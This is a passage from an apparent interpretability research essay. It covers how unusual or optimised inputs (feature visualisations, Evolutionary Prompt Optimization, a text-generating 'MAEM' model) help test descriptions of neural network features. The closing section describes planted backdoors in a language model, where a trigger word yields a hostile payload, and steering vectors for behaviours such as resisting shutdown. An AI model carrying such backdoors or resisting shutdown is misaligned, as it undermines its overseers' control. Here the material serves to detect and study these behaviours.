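Researchers can more easily decide between two descriptions of a feature or circuit if they know which properties are involved. In the example of the red pixel, the unwanted rule uses a property that never varied in training and that few people would think to test. Changing many seemingly irrelevant properties at random is an inefficient way to decide between two known descriptions, but it may reveal a dependence nobody suspected.

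The theorem also covers combinations that were rare in training. If a combination is at most ten times as common in the new data as it was in training, the guarantee still holds with slightly more than ten times as many training examples. But if a combination never occurred in training, no number of examples is enough. So a researcher can either collect more ordinary data or construct an edge input when a combination is rare, but must construct an edge input when it is missing.

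Sparsity is a big assumption, though. If superposition makes a unit depend slightly on hundreds of properties, the theorem is little help unless the joint distribution of those properties stays nearly the same. A preference for sparse rules gives us a reason to choose "green" over "grue", because "grue" depends on the date as well as the stone. But it doesn't help us choose between "golden retriever" and "floppy ears", because each names one property.

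Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the role of sparsity with census data. They trained classifiers on people in California to predict who earned more than $50,000, and tested them on people in Texas. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8%, with a classifier that used about 100 of the 711 available columns. With about 700 columns it fell to 77.3%, although accuracy on other Californians stayed around 87.6%. This fits the idea that the extra columns carried correlations specific to California. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment does not test the theorem's condition, because nobody knows which columns the true rule uses.

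### Ordinary data can separate descriptions too

The argument's weakest premise is probably that inputs separating floppy ears from golden retrievers are rare or absent. A photograph of a beagle would work as well as the toy rabbit, because beagles have floppy ears but are not golden retrievers. Large image collections contain plenty of beagles. A beagle is also much closer to typical data than a toy rabbit, so the risk of interference should be lower.

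*Feature Visualization* describes an example of this. Optimising an image for one neuron produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several images that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes, and the common element seemed to be fur. They then checked the dataset examples, which included a photograph of a spoon with a similar colour and texture to dog fur. This ordinary photograph was good evidence against the dog-head description. In this case, the synthetic images mainly helped by suggesting what to look for in the real ones.

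A larger ordinary sample is more likely to contain a separating case. Suppose one photograph in 10,000 shows the right combination of properties. A random sample of 1,000 photographs has about a 10% chance of including one, while a corpus of a million should include about 100. Those photographs might still be missing from a list of the twenty that activate the unit most strongly if golden retrievers activate it more. A researcher would find them by searching the corpus for floppy ears instead of high activations.

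It makes sense to search ordinary data first and construct inputs only when the search fails. The search is most likely to fail for combinations that people have little reason to write or photograph.

### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether responses to artificial inputs reveal what a neuron ordinarily does. Some study vision with artificial stimuli, such as bars and gratings, and others prefer photographs and films. The December 2005 issue of *Nature Neuroscience* included an essay from each side.

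*In praise of artifice* (Rust and Movshon, 2005) argues for using artificial stimuli instead of natural images, largely because so many properties of natural images are correlated. In a typical experiment, researchers show a neuron many images and look for what the ones that made it fire have in common. If the images are natural, the neuron may respond to a shared property, or only to something else that tends to accompany it. Researchers can try to correct for the correlations, but if they don't know how the system works, they have to make assumptions about the computation they are trying to discover.

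Rust and Movshon also point to five improvements researchers had made to the standard model of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. All five came from experiments with synthetic stimuli rather than natural images. One was the discovery that stimuli outside the region to which a neuron responds can suppress its response.

They still see two uses for natural images: exploring neurons that researchers know very little about, and checking whether a finished model predicts responses to real scenes. For artificial neural networks, this would mean using top dataset examples to suggest a description, constructed inputs to test it against alternatives, and new ordinary data to check how well it predicts. Most automated pipelines skip the test with constructed inputs.

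By contrast, Felsen and Dan (2005) argue in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital. They reason that the goal is to understand how the brain processes what an animal actually encounters, so researchers need to know how neurons respond to it.

In *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) studied how neurons in cats respond to natural and random images. They first worked out which pattern of light and dark each neuron preferred, then measured how strongly it responded to that pattern in both kinds of image. Each natural image was paired with a random one that had the same overall contrast and contained the preferred pattern at equal strength. The 14 neurons known as complex cells were markedly more sensitive to their patterns in natural images, while the 14 simple cells showed no significant difference.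 A researcher who used only random images would have underestimated how sensitive the complex cells are under normal conditions.

*Complex Cells in the Brain's Vision Center Tune in to Natural Scenes* (Gross, 2005) describes an experiment that used artificial images to find out which property of natural images these cells are sensitive to. Natural images differ from random ones both in how much contrast they have at each scale (their power spectrum) and in how the patterns at different scales line up to form edges (their phase). Photographs have both natural power and natural phase, so the researchers separated the two by making one set of images with natural power and random phase, and another with random power and natural phase. The cells were most sensitive to the images with natural phase. These images are a good model for inputs at the edge of the training data because they keep one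 natural property and remove another that normally accompanies it.

*Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 172 retinal cells from marmosets, gives another reason for caution. The researchers fitted two simple models to each cell, one using its responses to random flickering pixels (noise) and the other using its responses to natural movies. To test whether a model's spatial filter carried over to the other stimulus, they froze the filter, refitted the rest of the model to that stimulus, and compared the predictions with those of a model fitted entirely to it. Using movie filters on noise lowered the correlation between predicted and actual responses by 0.08 to 0.20, depending on the type of cell, while using noise filters on movies lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.08.

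Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells themselves adapt to the stimulus. For example, all four types of cell were influenced more by the area around the centre of their field of view when they responded to movies. The study did not compare the two sets of filters on a third stimulus, so some of the difference may come from how well each stimulus reveals a cell's properties.

The weights of a trained network normally stay fixed while researchers test it, so its components don't adapt as a retina might. But a short description of a component, like the models of the retinal cells, is a simplification that may be accurate for one kind of input and wrong for another. A description that fails on an edge input may still be a good summary of what the component does on ordinary data. How much the failure matters depends on whether a component's function includes its behaviour on inputs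 that it rarely or never received in training.

### Stronger than the real thing

An input that produces an unusually strong response can mislead us about what the response is for. In research on animal behaviour, Nikolaas Tinbergen found that birds would sit on giant, bright blue plaster eggs in preference to their own. He called such objects supernormal stimuli, because they exaggerate a feature of the natural object and provoke a stronger response than it does. The plaster eggs showed that the birds' response depended on properties such as size and colour and did not require a real egg, but it would be wrong to conclude that the response exists to help birds find plaster eggs.

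Exaggerated responses can be a by-product of learning. *Endless forms of sexual selection* describes how this can happen when an animal learns to respond to one stimulus and not to another. The animal may then respond most strongly to a stimulus beyond the one it learned to favour, on the side away from the one it learned to ignore. Or its response may keep growing in that direction.

*Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* reports that rats trained to approach a panel of a certain length were later drawn significantly more strongly to a panel twice as long. Components of a neural network might behave in the same way, since training does not directly penalise responses to values that never occur in the data. An input optimised for the highest possible activation could then show which property a component responds to but mislead about how much of that property is normal. Someone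 who searched only for the panel that attracted the rats most would learn that they respond to length, but would get the training length wrong.

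## How are edge inputs made, and how is their strangeness measured?

Some researchers build edge inputs by hand and control exactly what changes from one to the next. Others use a search algorithm, which can find inputs nobody would have thought of but gives less control over what else changes.

### Varying one property at a time

The most controlled method, which comes from neuroscience, is to vary a single property in small steps and record the component's activation at each step. Plotting the activations gives a tuning curve. Many neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex, respond to convex or concave stretches of an object's outline at particular positions around its centre. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* uses controlled shapes to look for the same kind of tuning in an artificial network.

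In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a curve detector in InceptionV1 (neuron 379 in layer 3b). Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. Photographs also aren't labeled with the orientation or radius of their curves. The researchers therefore drew their own curves and varied both properties.

Some of these plain drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. That figure measures how strongly the neuron responded, not how unusual the drawings were. The neuron responded to a narrow range of orientations but a wide range of radii, and it responded weakly even to straight edges.

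The neuron's weak response to edges suggested that it might respond to any shape with the right orientation, not just curves. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues drew angles made of two straight lines. The neuron responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. They then rounded off the corner in steps, and the neuron's peak activation rose with each one, as expected if the neuron detects curves.

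A single drawing could easily have been misleading, because changes in orientation or curvature that people can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. Testing a series of drawings shows which responses are part of a trend.

A series can only test properties that somebody thought to vary, though. Cammarata and colleagues measured how a neuron in the next layer responded to curves at every orientation. It seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Dataset examples explained the extra responses, because they showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

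For text, the closest equivalent is a set of prompts that differ in one word. If a feature seems to respond to "stop" after "don't", a researcher can compare "please don't stop" with "please do stop" and "please don't start". Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, automate such comparisons. At each position in a prompt, they try 32 other tokens and record how far a neuron's activation falls. In the language model Pythia-12B, only tokens near the end of the prompt mattered much for a neuron in layer 2, while a neuron in layer 17 depended on earlier tokens too.

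### Images that excite and inhibit at the same time

A neuron can be inactive for different reasons. For a neuron that detects bananas, a brick wall might produce positive contributions from the previous layer that add up to 0.1 and negative ones that add up to −0.6. A duck's bill, which is also yellow and curved, might produce totals of 5 and −5.5. (These numbers are invented.) The sum is −0.5 both times, so the neuron stays inactive, but only the duck's bill shows that something in the network is stopping it from firing.

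Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, look for images like the duck's bill. They estimate how much each activation in an earlier layer contributes to the target neuron's total by multiplying the activation by its gradient, the rate at which the total changes as that activation changes. They add up the positive and negative contributions separately, and call an image "maximally tense" if both sums are large. For their visualisations, they choose images where the two sums nearly cancel and leave the neuron just short of firing.

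The images with the most negative totals are less useful, because ReLU discards how negative a total is. They are also hard to interpret. In an experiment by Hamblin and colleagues, people who had seen the images that excite a neuron could learn to predict which images inhibit it most, but only for neurons in the network's first layer and not in later layers.

The researchers tried their method on the same curve detector, neuron 379. Some tense images had a curve at the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another. In others, the excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, which was harder to interpret. To separate excitation from inhibition, they optimised one image to strengthen the positive contributions and another to strengthen the negative ones.

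Tense images are ordinary photographs, so they are near misses and usually not edge inputs. But they suggest what to vary when making an edge input, because removing whatever inhibits the neuron should make it fire.

Superposition can produce the same pattern as a side effect. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output, but with fewer, the inputs had to share neurons, and each one also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images were tense for many neurons, which suggests that such interference was common there. Tense images are therefore more reliable in early layers.

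### Optimising an image

Activation maximisation creates an input from scratch. The search starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, while the network's weights stay fixed:

new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised without constraints for the "bell pepper" output of a classifier called CaffeNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but people see only noise. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for unnatural images from the output and maximise the difference. The penalty may apply to extreme pixel values or to sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Researchers also commonly shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each optimisation step, so that the result can't depend on the exact position of each pixel.

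These constraints make small patches look natural but have little effect on the image as a whole. An image optimised to show a bell pepper often contains several scattered pieces of pepper instead. The network may never have learned the shape of a whole pepper, or adding more shiny green skin may have been easier than forming one. Some researchers avoid the problem by searching only among images that a trained generator can produce, although the generator then influences the result.

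Maximising a neuron's activation alone may also fail to show what is distinctive about it. An image optimised for the "hartebeest" output will probably activate "impala" strongly too, because the two antelopes look alike. Researchers can instead maximise the neuron's activation relative to the rest of its layer.

Another problem is that searches from different random starting points often end in similar images, even when the neuron responds to several kinds of thing. One remedy is to optimise an image to activate two neurons at once. Optimising for "bird" together with "apron", and then for "bird" together with "candles", gives two very different pictures of birds. Pairing neurons also produces combinations that few photographs contain.

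### Why text is harder

Text inputs are harder to optimise than images because tokens are discrete and can't be adjusted in small steps as pixel values can. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) got around this in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* by letting the input be any weighted mixture of BERT's 30,522 tokens. They optimised a one-token input for each of 924 neurons. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the real word that activated each neuron most.

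The optimised mixtures did not resemble words. On a scale where identical directions score 1, their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12. For comparison, "sofa" scores 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised mixture was not the word that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that real words use only about 3% of a neuron's potential, and they doubt that words can explain what it encodes. But BERT never receives such mixtures when it processes text, so the other 97% may not affect anything it does. Their result is a better reason to restrict searches to real tokens than to give up on explaining neurons with words.

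### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues search among real tokens with an algorithm called Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It looks for prompts that activate a component strongly and are also fluent. The measure of fluency is cross-entropy, which is how surprising a language model finds each token given the ones before it, averaged over the prompt. EPO maximises

activation − λ × cross-entropy

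where λ is a weight that sets how much fluency matters.

The best weight varies between neurons. For one neuron in layer 12 of Pythia-12B, prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4 already reached an activation of 4.6, and allowing gibberish raised it only to 6.8. For a neuron in layer 2, the best prompt with a cross-entropy below 4.5 reached only 2.6, while gibberish reached 6.7. EPO therefore uses eight weights at once, spread between 0.1 and 10, and keeps one prompt for each:

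1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use gradients to estimate how much every possible token at every position would improve the objective. Keep the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one randomly chosen token with one of the promising ones.
4. Run the model on all 256 new prompts. For each of the eight weights, keep the prompt that scores best. One prompt can win under several weights.
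5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, pick a weight at random, keep only the prompt that is best for that weight, and rebuild the population from it.

The search is restarted because it often gets stuck. For example, if an important word has two tokens, replacing only one usually produces nonsense, so the search may never reach the word. A restart makes the results worse at first, but within ten rounds they are usually better than before at every level of fluency.

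Two prompts that EPO found for the same neuron show what the weight does. The more fluent prompt has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, and the stranger one has an activation of 10.16 and a cross-entropy of 8.16. With a weight of 0.1, the stranger prompt scores higher, at 9.34 against 6.99. With a weight of 1, the fluent prompt scores higher, at 3.86 against 2.00. The two scores are equal at a weight of about 0.6.

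The gradients in step 2 are only a rough guide. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested them on SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. Among the promising tokens, those with higher estimates were barely more likely to improve the prompt, although the biggest improvements tended to come from those with the highest estimates. The algorithm therefore has to run the model on every new prompt.

### How surprising is a prompt?

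Cross-entropy also gives a rough measure of how far a prompt is from the training distribution. Thompson and colleagues measured it for 12-token pieces of the Pile, Pythia's training corpus. The mean was 3.7, meaning the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 1 in 40, and the standard deviation was 1.1. They treat a prompt as within the training distribution if its cross-entropy is below 6, which is roughly two standard deviations above the mean.

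These figures apply only to short texts. A model predicts better when it has more context, so a cross-entropy that is normal for 12 tokens would be high for a whole page.

The average can also hide a single strange token. If eleven tokens each have a cross-entropy of 3 and the twelfth has one of 15, the average is 4, which looks ordinary. This matters because edge inputs are often normal text with one unexpected word.

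Text that is hard to predict is not always unusual. A random phone number is hard to predict, but the web is full of phone numbers. Conversely, a prompt that keeps repeating one word soon becomes easy to predict, although people rarely write that way. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson et al., 2025) excludes prompts with a cross-entropy below 3 for this reason. It also warns that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and depends on the model that computes it.

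Cross-entropy agrees with human judgement about fluency. On a sample of texts, Graham and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between low cross-entropy and people's ratings. But a fluent prompt can still combine properties that never occurred together in training, and separating two descriptions depends on that combination.

The choice of scoring model depends on the goal. Thompson and colleagues found that larger scoring models led to prompts that people found easier to understand. But if the goal is to keep prompts likely under the studied model, that model's own cross-entropy is probably the better measure.

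### The "example" neuron

In the most detailed case, Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. Prompts that raised the neuron's activation above 5 nearly always contained a phrase for introducing an example, such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg" or the Spanish "ejemplo". Misspellings like "exmaple", which a researcher would have to scan a lot of text to find, also activated the neuron.

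The table lists some of the prompts by their last words. The third column gives each cross-entropy in standard deviations from the mean for the Pile.

| End of the prompt | Cross-entropy | Distance from the mean | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.48 | −0.2 | 7.34 |
| "(ie example, if" | 3.81 | 0.1 | 6.71 |
| "Exsample" | 3.89 | 0.2 | 5.04 |
| "(For exampl," | 6.85 | 2.9 | 8.06 |
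| "for EX'd example" | 7.25 | 3.2 | 8.85 |
| "(so for example" | 7.68 | 3.6 | 10.13 |
| "example f.ie." | 8.02 | 3.9 | 7.43 |

The combinations are the most interesting inputs because they can help show whether the neuron detects one general idea or adds up separate signals for each phrase. Ordinary text can't easily show this, since a writer normally uses either "i.e." or "for example". If the neuron adds up signals, "i.e. for example" should activate it more than either phrase alone. Thompson and colleagues report that it does, and they think the neuron detects several phrases. *Fluent dreaming for language models*, their blog post about the work, gives "example f.ie." as another combination that activates the neuron more than the usual phrases, and notes that it probably never appeared in the model's training data.

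The prompts in the table don't show whether the combinations have an advantage, because the words before the phrase also differ. "So for example" reached 7.34 at the end of a fairly natural sentence and 10.13 after a string of unrelated words, a larger difference than any advantage of the combinations. A better test would change only the phrase, as in a hand-built series.

Thompson and colleagues also compared EPO's prompts with the top 64 examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. Some of EPO's prompts were much stranger and had much higher activations. But strangeness can't explain the whole difference, because even at a cross-entropy of about 4, which is normal for the Pile, EPO reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset examples did.

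A single run of EPO can miss all of this, because the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random starting prompts. Many unrelated prompts also activate the neuron up to about 5, so a researcher with only an unlucky run might never have noticed the example phrases. For the same reason, "responds to examples" describes only the neuron's strong activations.

EPO was much less helpful for neuron 1000 in layer 3. It found prompts that activated the neuron more strongly than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6, but these prompts had no clear theme. Some contained words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", others contained list numbers such as "1:", and the word "depending" also had a strong effect. The neuron is probably polysemantic even at its highest activations. If so, a stronger input won't make it easier to describe.

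EPO doesn't always beat dataset examples. Thompson and colleagues tried to align Pythia's internal state with random directions, 50 in each of seven layers. EPO did best when they allowed any prompt, but when they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better.

### Fluency and activation in SAE features

Graham and colleagues built ContextBench, a benchmark for this kind of search that includes 205 SAE features. On the 102 features from Gemma 2 2B, they compared EPO with top dataset examples, prompts written by GPT-4o, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an older algorithm that swaps tokens in the same way but doesn't account for fluency. They counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

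EPO reached a higher activation than the dataset examples for about 95% of features. It also reached a higher activation than GPT-4o for 97% of features, even though GPT-4o was given the dataset examples and a description of the feature. On average, EPO's activations were 3.1 times the highest value recorded for the feature in a corpus.

The average may be unreliable, because one dataset example supposedly reached 35 times the corpus maximum, which suggests that the scaling went wrong for some features. The range of 3 to 9 is also very generous. On the scale for 12-token pieces of the Pile, 9 is nearly five standard deviations above the mean, although figures from different models aren't strictly comparable. Fewer than half of GPT-4o's prompts fell within the range, probably because many were too predictable. EPO's lead over GPT-4o is too large for this to explain fully, but the results don't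 show that EPO's prompts were close to ordinary text.

Graham and colleagues also tried two ways to get EPO unstuck. In one, GPT-4o periodically writes new variations of the best prompts. In the other, the algorithm keeps the tokens that activate the feature most, and a second language model rewrites most of the rest. The latter method beat plain EPO on 60% of features and lost on 37%.

In two cases, the optimised prompts corrected a misleading impression of a feature. One feature responded more strongly to famous people from the past than to recent celebrities, although its dataset examples suggested that it responded mainly to recent ones. Another responded mostly to the number "1", but its description in Neuronpedia was misleading. GPT-4o relied on that description and wrote the wrong kind of prompt, while EPO worked from the activations and found the right kind.

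Cardoso and colleagues' results seem to contradict the benchmark. On 486 features from the same model, GCG beat EPO 63% of the time, whereas in ContextBench EPO beat GCG for 92% of features. The results probably differ mainly because Cardoso and colleagues compared activations without regard to fluency. They also ran GCG six times independently per feature, while EPO searched for prompts with different levels of fluency, which were often minor variations of each other. Their own algorithm, ADAPT, first builds prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps several groups of prompts separate so that one early success doesn't displace the rest. It beat EPO on 79% of features and GCG on 70%.

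Cardoso and colleagues also question whether fluency is worth pursuing. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations its prompts produced, and larger penalties lowered them more. Three raters judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed each feature's pattern. A moderate penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Prompts with higher activations got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.65 for GCG without a penalty.

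However, the raters could see each feature's description and top dataset examples, and the highest rating was for prompts that clearly matched those examples. The experiment therefore tested whether people could recognise a known pattern in gibberish, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. Fluency also keeps the input close to ordinary text, where other features are less likely to interfere, and the ratings don't measure this benefit.

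Compute time limits how widely researchers can use these searches, because each one covers a single feature, whereas a corpus scan covers many at once. An EPO run took about 200 seconds on one GPU, and the searches by Cardoso and colleagues took about 80. At 80 seconds per feature, searching all 16,384 features of an SAE would take about 15 days. Optimisation makes more sense for a few features that researchers already have reason to study.

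Prompt optimisation can also target two features at once. Cardoso and colleagues used it on a feature for the Marvel films and one for magnets, and got a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. This doesn't work for every pair, because two features that each respond to a different single word can't both be highly active on the same token.

Combining features in this way comes close to making edge inputs that can separate two descriptions. But all of these algorithms reward high activation, and both descriptions may predict high activation for the prompt they select. Golan and colleagues made their controversial digits by directly rewarding disagreement between two models. A researcher using EPO still has to work out which of its prompts the competing descriptions disagree about.

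## Do edge inputs lead to better descriptions of features?

Unusual inputs can help researchers propose a description of a component or test one they already have. Most direct comparisons measure only how well the inputs help with proposing descriptions. People or models see either synthetic examples or dataset examples, then predict how the component responds to ordinary data. Dataset examples usually work better. Testing descriptions on purpose-made inputs looks more promising, but the experiments so far don't show how much of the improvement comes from the tests.

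### Predicting how a vision unit responds

The first comparisons used human participants. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed participants reference images for a unit in InceptionV1. Some were photographs that activated the unit very strongly or very weakly, and others were synthetic images made with the optimisation method from *Feature Visualization*. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the unit more.

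Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. With only one reference image, the figures were 65% and 73%. Photographs also helped experts more, so lay people's inexperience with synthetic images doesn't explain the difference.

The synthetic images clearly contained useful information, but less than the photographs did. However, participants had to predict the response to photographs, a task where photographs should help most. The experiment didn't test which kind of image is better for choosing between two descriptions that agree on every photograph.

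A second experiment addressed that question more directly. If synthetic images isolate what makes a unit fire, as *Feature Visualization* argued, seeing them should help people predict how the unit responds when part of a photograph is covered. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) covered a square patch of a photograph in one of two places and asked people which patch changed the unit's activation more. People were right 60% of the time without reference images, 68% with synthetic images, and 66 to 67% with alternatives such as dataset photographs.

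So when the test images were slightly unusual, photographs lost their advantage, and people did about equally well with synthetic images. All the scores were also close to the 60% that people managed with no help, so the task could only have revealed a large difference.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original task again in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collecting more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine vision models. Photographs again helped more than synthetic images, and units in the newer models were no easier to predict than those in InceptionV1.

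Participants in all three experiments had to work with the images they were given. They couldn't make new images to test their guesses, such as a picture of fur without a dog to check whether a unit detects fur. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well synthetic images work as tests.

### A model that writes activating text

The most thorough comparison for language models is in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (November 2026). The paper introduces the MAEM (maximally-activating example metamodel), a language model that writes text to activate a given direction in another language model. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization needs a new search for every direction, but after one long training run, a MAEM can write dozens of texts for a new direction in a few seconds.

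The researchers studied Qwen3.6-27B. They used directions in its residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to, as it stands after layer 42. They trained the MAEM in three steps:

1. They copied Qwen and gave the copy a way to receive a direction, by adding it to the copy's internal state at a placeholder token.
2. They trained the copy on 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Half the directions were states that Qwen had computed while reading web pages, each paired with the text that produced it. The other half came from SAE features, each paired with a top dataset example.
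3. They had the copy write new texts, ran each one through the original Qwen, and rewarded texts that produced a state close to the target direction.

The score for a text is

score = highest cosine similarity between the direction and Qwen's state at any token

where 1 means that the two point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. In training, the researchers computed it over the last 16 tokens and subtracted a small penalty for length.

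On 486 states from new web pages, a single text generated by the MAEM scored 0.76 on average, after correcting for what all of Qwen's states have in common. The best match in a 10-million-token corpus scored 0.57. Doubling the corpus added only about 0.025, so at that rate the corpus would have to be more than 100 times larger to match one generated text.

The generated texts stayed natural even though nothing in the reward encouraged this. On another 400 states from web pages, the generated texts were slightly more predictable to a second language model, Gemma-4-31B, than the original passages were, and a judge rated them at least as coherent as the originals in 67% of pairs. For example, for a passage about how milk varies between mothers, the MAEM generated sentences about mothers with different gut bacteria.

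The texts are therefore synthetic, but most are probably not edge inputs. The study mainly tests what happens when examples no longer have to come from a corpus, and reveals much less about examples that are far from the training distribution. (The fluency measurements cover only states from real text, so texts for SAE features and other directions may be stranger.)

The researchers then gave the MAEM 512 features from an SAE that it had not been trained on. With eight texts per feature, at least one text activated the feature 89% of the time. For about 30% of features, the best of the eight was expected to exceed the highest activation in the 10-million-token corpus. With 64 texts, at least one activated the feature 94% of the time, and at least one exceeded the corpus maximum 46% of the time.

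None of the 64 texts worked for 6.5% of features. Rare features were much harder. Eight texts were enough 62% of the time for the rarest quarter of features and at least 97% of the time for the other three quarters.

The researchers sorted the failures by what each feature responds to, using a larger sample of about 2,000 features. The MAEM failed on 1.6% of features that respond to topics and 4.5% of features that respond to words, but on 25% of features for lists and tables, 34% of features for text that copies earlier text, and 38% of features for fixed templates. The researchers suggest that the direction of such a feature doesn't contain enough information about the structure in which the feature fires.

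When Claude Opus 5 was given 16 corpus examples of a feature and wrote eight new texts, at least one text activated the feature 95% of the time, compared with 89% for the MAEM on the same features. For the rarest quarter of features, the rates were 85% and 62%. Corpus examples were therefore a better starting point than the feature's direction, even for writing synthetic text.

The MAEM's failures might still be useful. The researchers found that they were coherent texts about something close to the feature's real subject, so they are likely near misses, though the study didn't use them as near misses.

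### Specific but narrow descriptions

Strongly activating texts did not lead to better descriptions. For each of the 512 features, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote one description from the 16 strongest corpus examples and another from the 16 strongest of the MAEM's 64 texts. It then used each description in a detection test on new corpus excerpts.

| Examples behind the description | Activating excerpts accepted | Inactive excerpts rejected | Average of the two |
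|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 71% | 91% | 81% |
| MAEM | 38% | 99% | 68% |

Descriptions based on the MAEM's texts were almost never too broad, but they left out most of what activates the feature. For example, one feature responds to reports of scientific findings. Its strongest corpus examples were about disease genes, a successful cancer drug and newly detected variants, and the description based on them was about words for scientific discovery, such as "identified", "revealed" and "uncover". The MAEM's best texts activated the feature slightly more strongly, but they were all versions of one sentence, in which an analysis identifies dozens of known compounds. The description based on these texts was about computational analyses that find "known and novel compounds". It scored 0.62, compared with 0.88 for the description based on the corpus examples.

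The most likely cause is a lack of variety. The researchers measured this with the Vendi score, which roughly counts how many distinct texts a set contains. Out of eight, the MAEM's texts scored 2.2, corpus examples 2.9, and the texts that Claude Opus 5 wrote from corpus examples 3.4. Training rewarded each of the MAEM's texts only for its own match with the direction, so the MAEM got no extra reward for finding a second kind of text that worked.

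Choosing the 16 most varied of the 64 texts, instead of the 16 strongest, raised the score only from 0.68 to 0.69. All 64 texts may show the same aspect of the feature. Descriptions based on texts from Claude Opus 5 might have done better, but the researchers didn't try them.

With the MAEM's texts, the share of activating excerpts accepted was lower by 27 to 37 percentage points in every part of the activation range, including the top. Neglect of weak activations, which such strong texts might cause, therefore cannot fully explain the drop. The corpus examples were also the strongest available, so the comparison was not between extreme examples and typical ones.

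The comparison favours the corpus in two ways. All the test excerpts came from a corpus, and nobody repeated the test with generated excerpts. The corpus examples were also longer. Sonnet saw about 1,020 tokens per feature from the corpus and 545 from the MAEM, and it's unclear how much of the gap comes from this difference in length. Sonnet also refused to describe 56 features from the MAEM's texts but only 6 from the corpus, although counting refusals as guesses barely changes the result (0.66 against 0.81).

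A narrow description can still be the better one, because the test used equal numbers of activating and inactive excerpts, while most real text doesn't activate a given feature. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 1,000 excerpts activate a feature and that the rates in the table hold for all of them. The corpus-based description would match about 35 of the activating excerpts and 84 of the inactive ones, so only 30% of its matches would activate the feature. The MAEM-based description would match 19 and 13, which raises that share to nearly 60%. The corpus-based description is better for finding as many cases as possible, but the MAEM-based one is better when avoiding false alarms matters more.

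### Steering vectors and backdoors

Generated text did much better when the goal was to recognise a direction's meaning. The researchers used two kinds of steering vector (a direction added to a model's activations to change its output). For 334 concepts, they subtracted the model's average activations on 48 texts without the concept from its average activations on 48 texts with it. For 119 behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, they trained a vector on pairs of statements. A judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read eight texts for each vector and chose the vector's meaning from ten options.

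The other test used backdoors that the researchers planted themselves, so the right answer is known. They trained 48 small additions to Qwen's weights, each making the model produce a few unrelated words (the payload) after a certain trigger. For instance, the trigger "Norway" leads to "rage, hate, destroy". Each addition has a read direction, which detects the trigger, and a write direction, which produces the payload. Of the triggers, 32 were ordinary words and 16 were three-digit codes.

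The table gives the share of steering vectors that the judge identified and, for backdoors, the share of texts that contained the trigger or a word from the payload.

| Target | Corpus search | MAEM |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for a concept | 61.4% | 95.8% |
| Steering vector for a behaviour | 51.3% | 83.7% |
| Trigger, when it is a word | 49% | 69% |
| Payload, when the trigger is a word | 2% | 85% |
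| Trigger, when it is a code | 5% | 0% |
| Payload, when the trigger is a code | 2% | 21% |

The task is probably one reason the order reversed for steering vectors. A judge choosing between ten options needs only one clear example, so the MAEM's lack of variety hardly matters, and a single text from it was enough for 93.7% of the concepts. The other reason is that an SAE learns its features from a model's activations on real text, so a corpus usually contains good examples of them, while a steering vector need not match anything that people often write. For a vector about wanting to remove safety precautions, corpus search returned a passage about the Torah, and the MAEM generated a text saying that Nikola Tesla regretted restrictions because they limit "the good that could be done".

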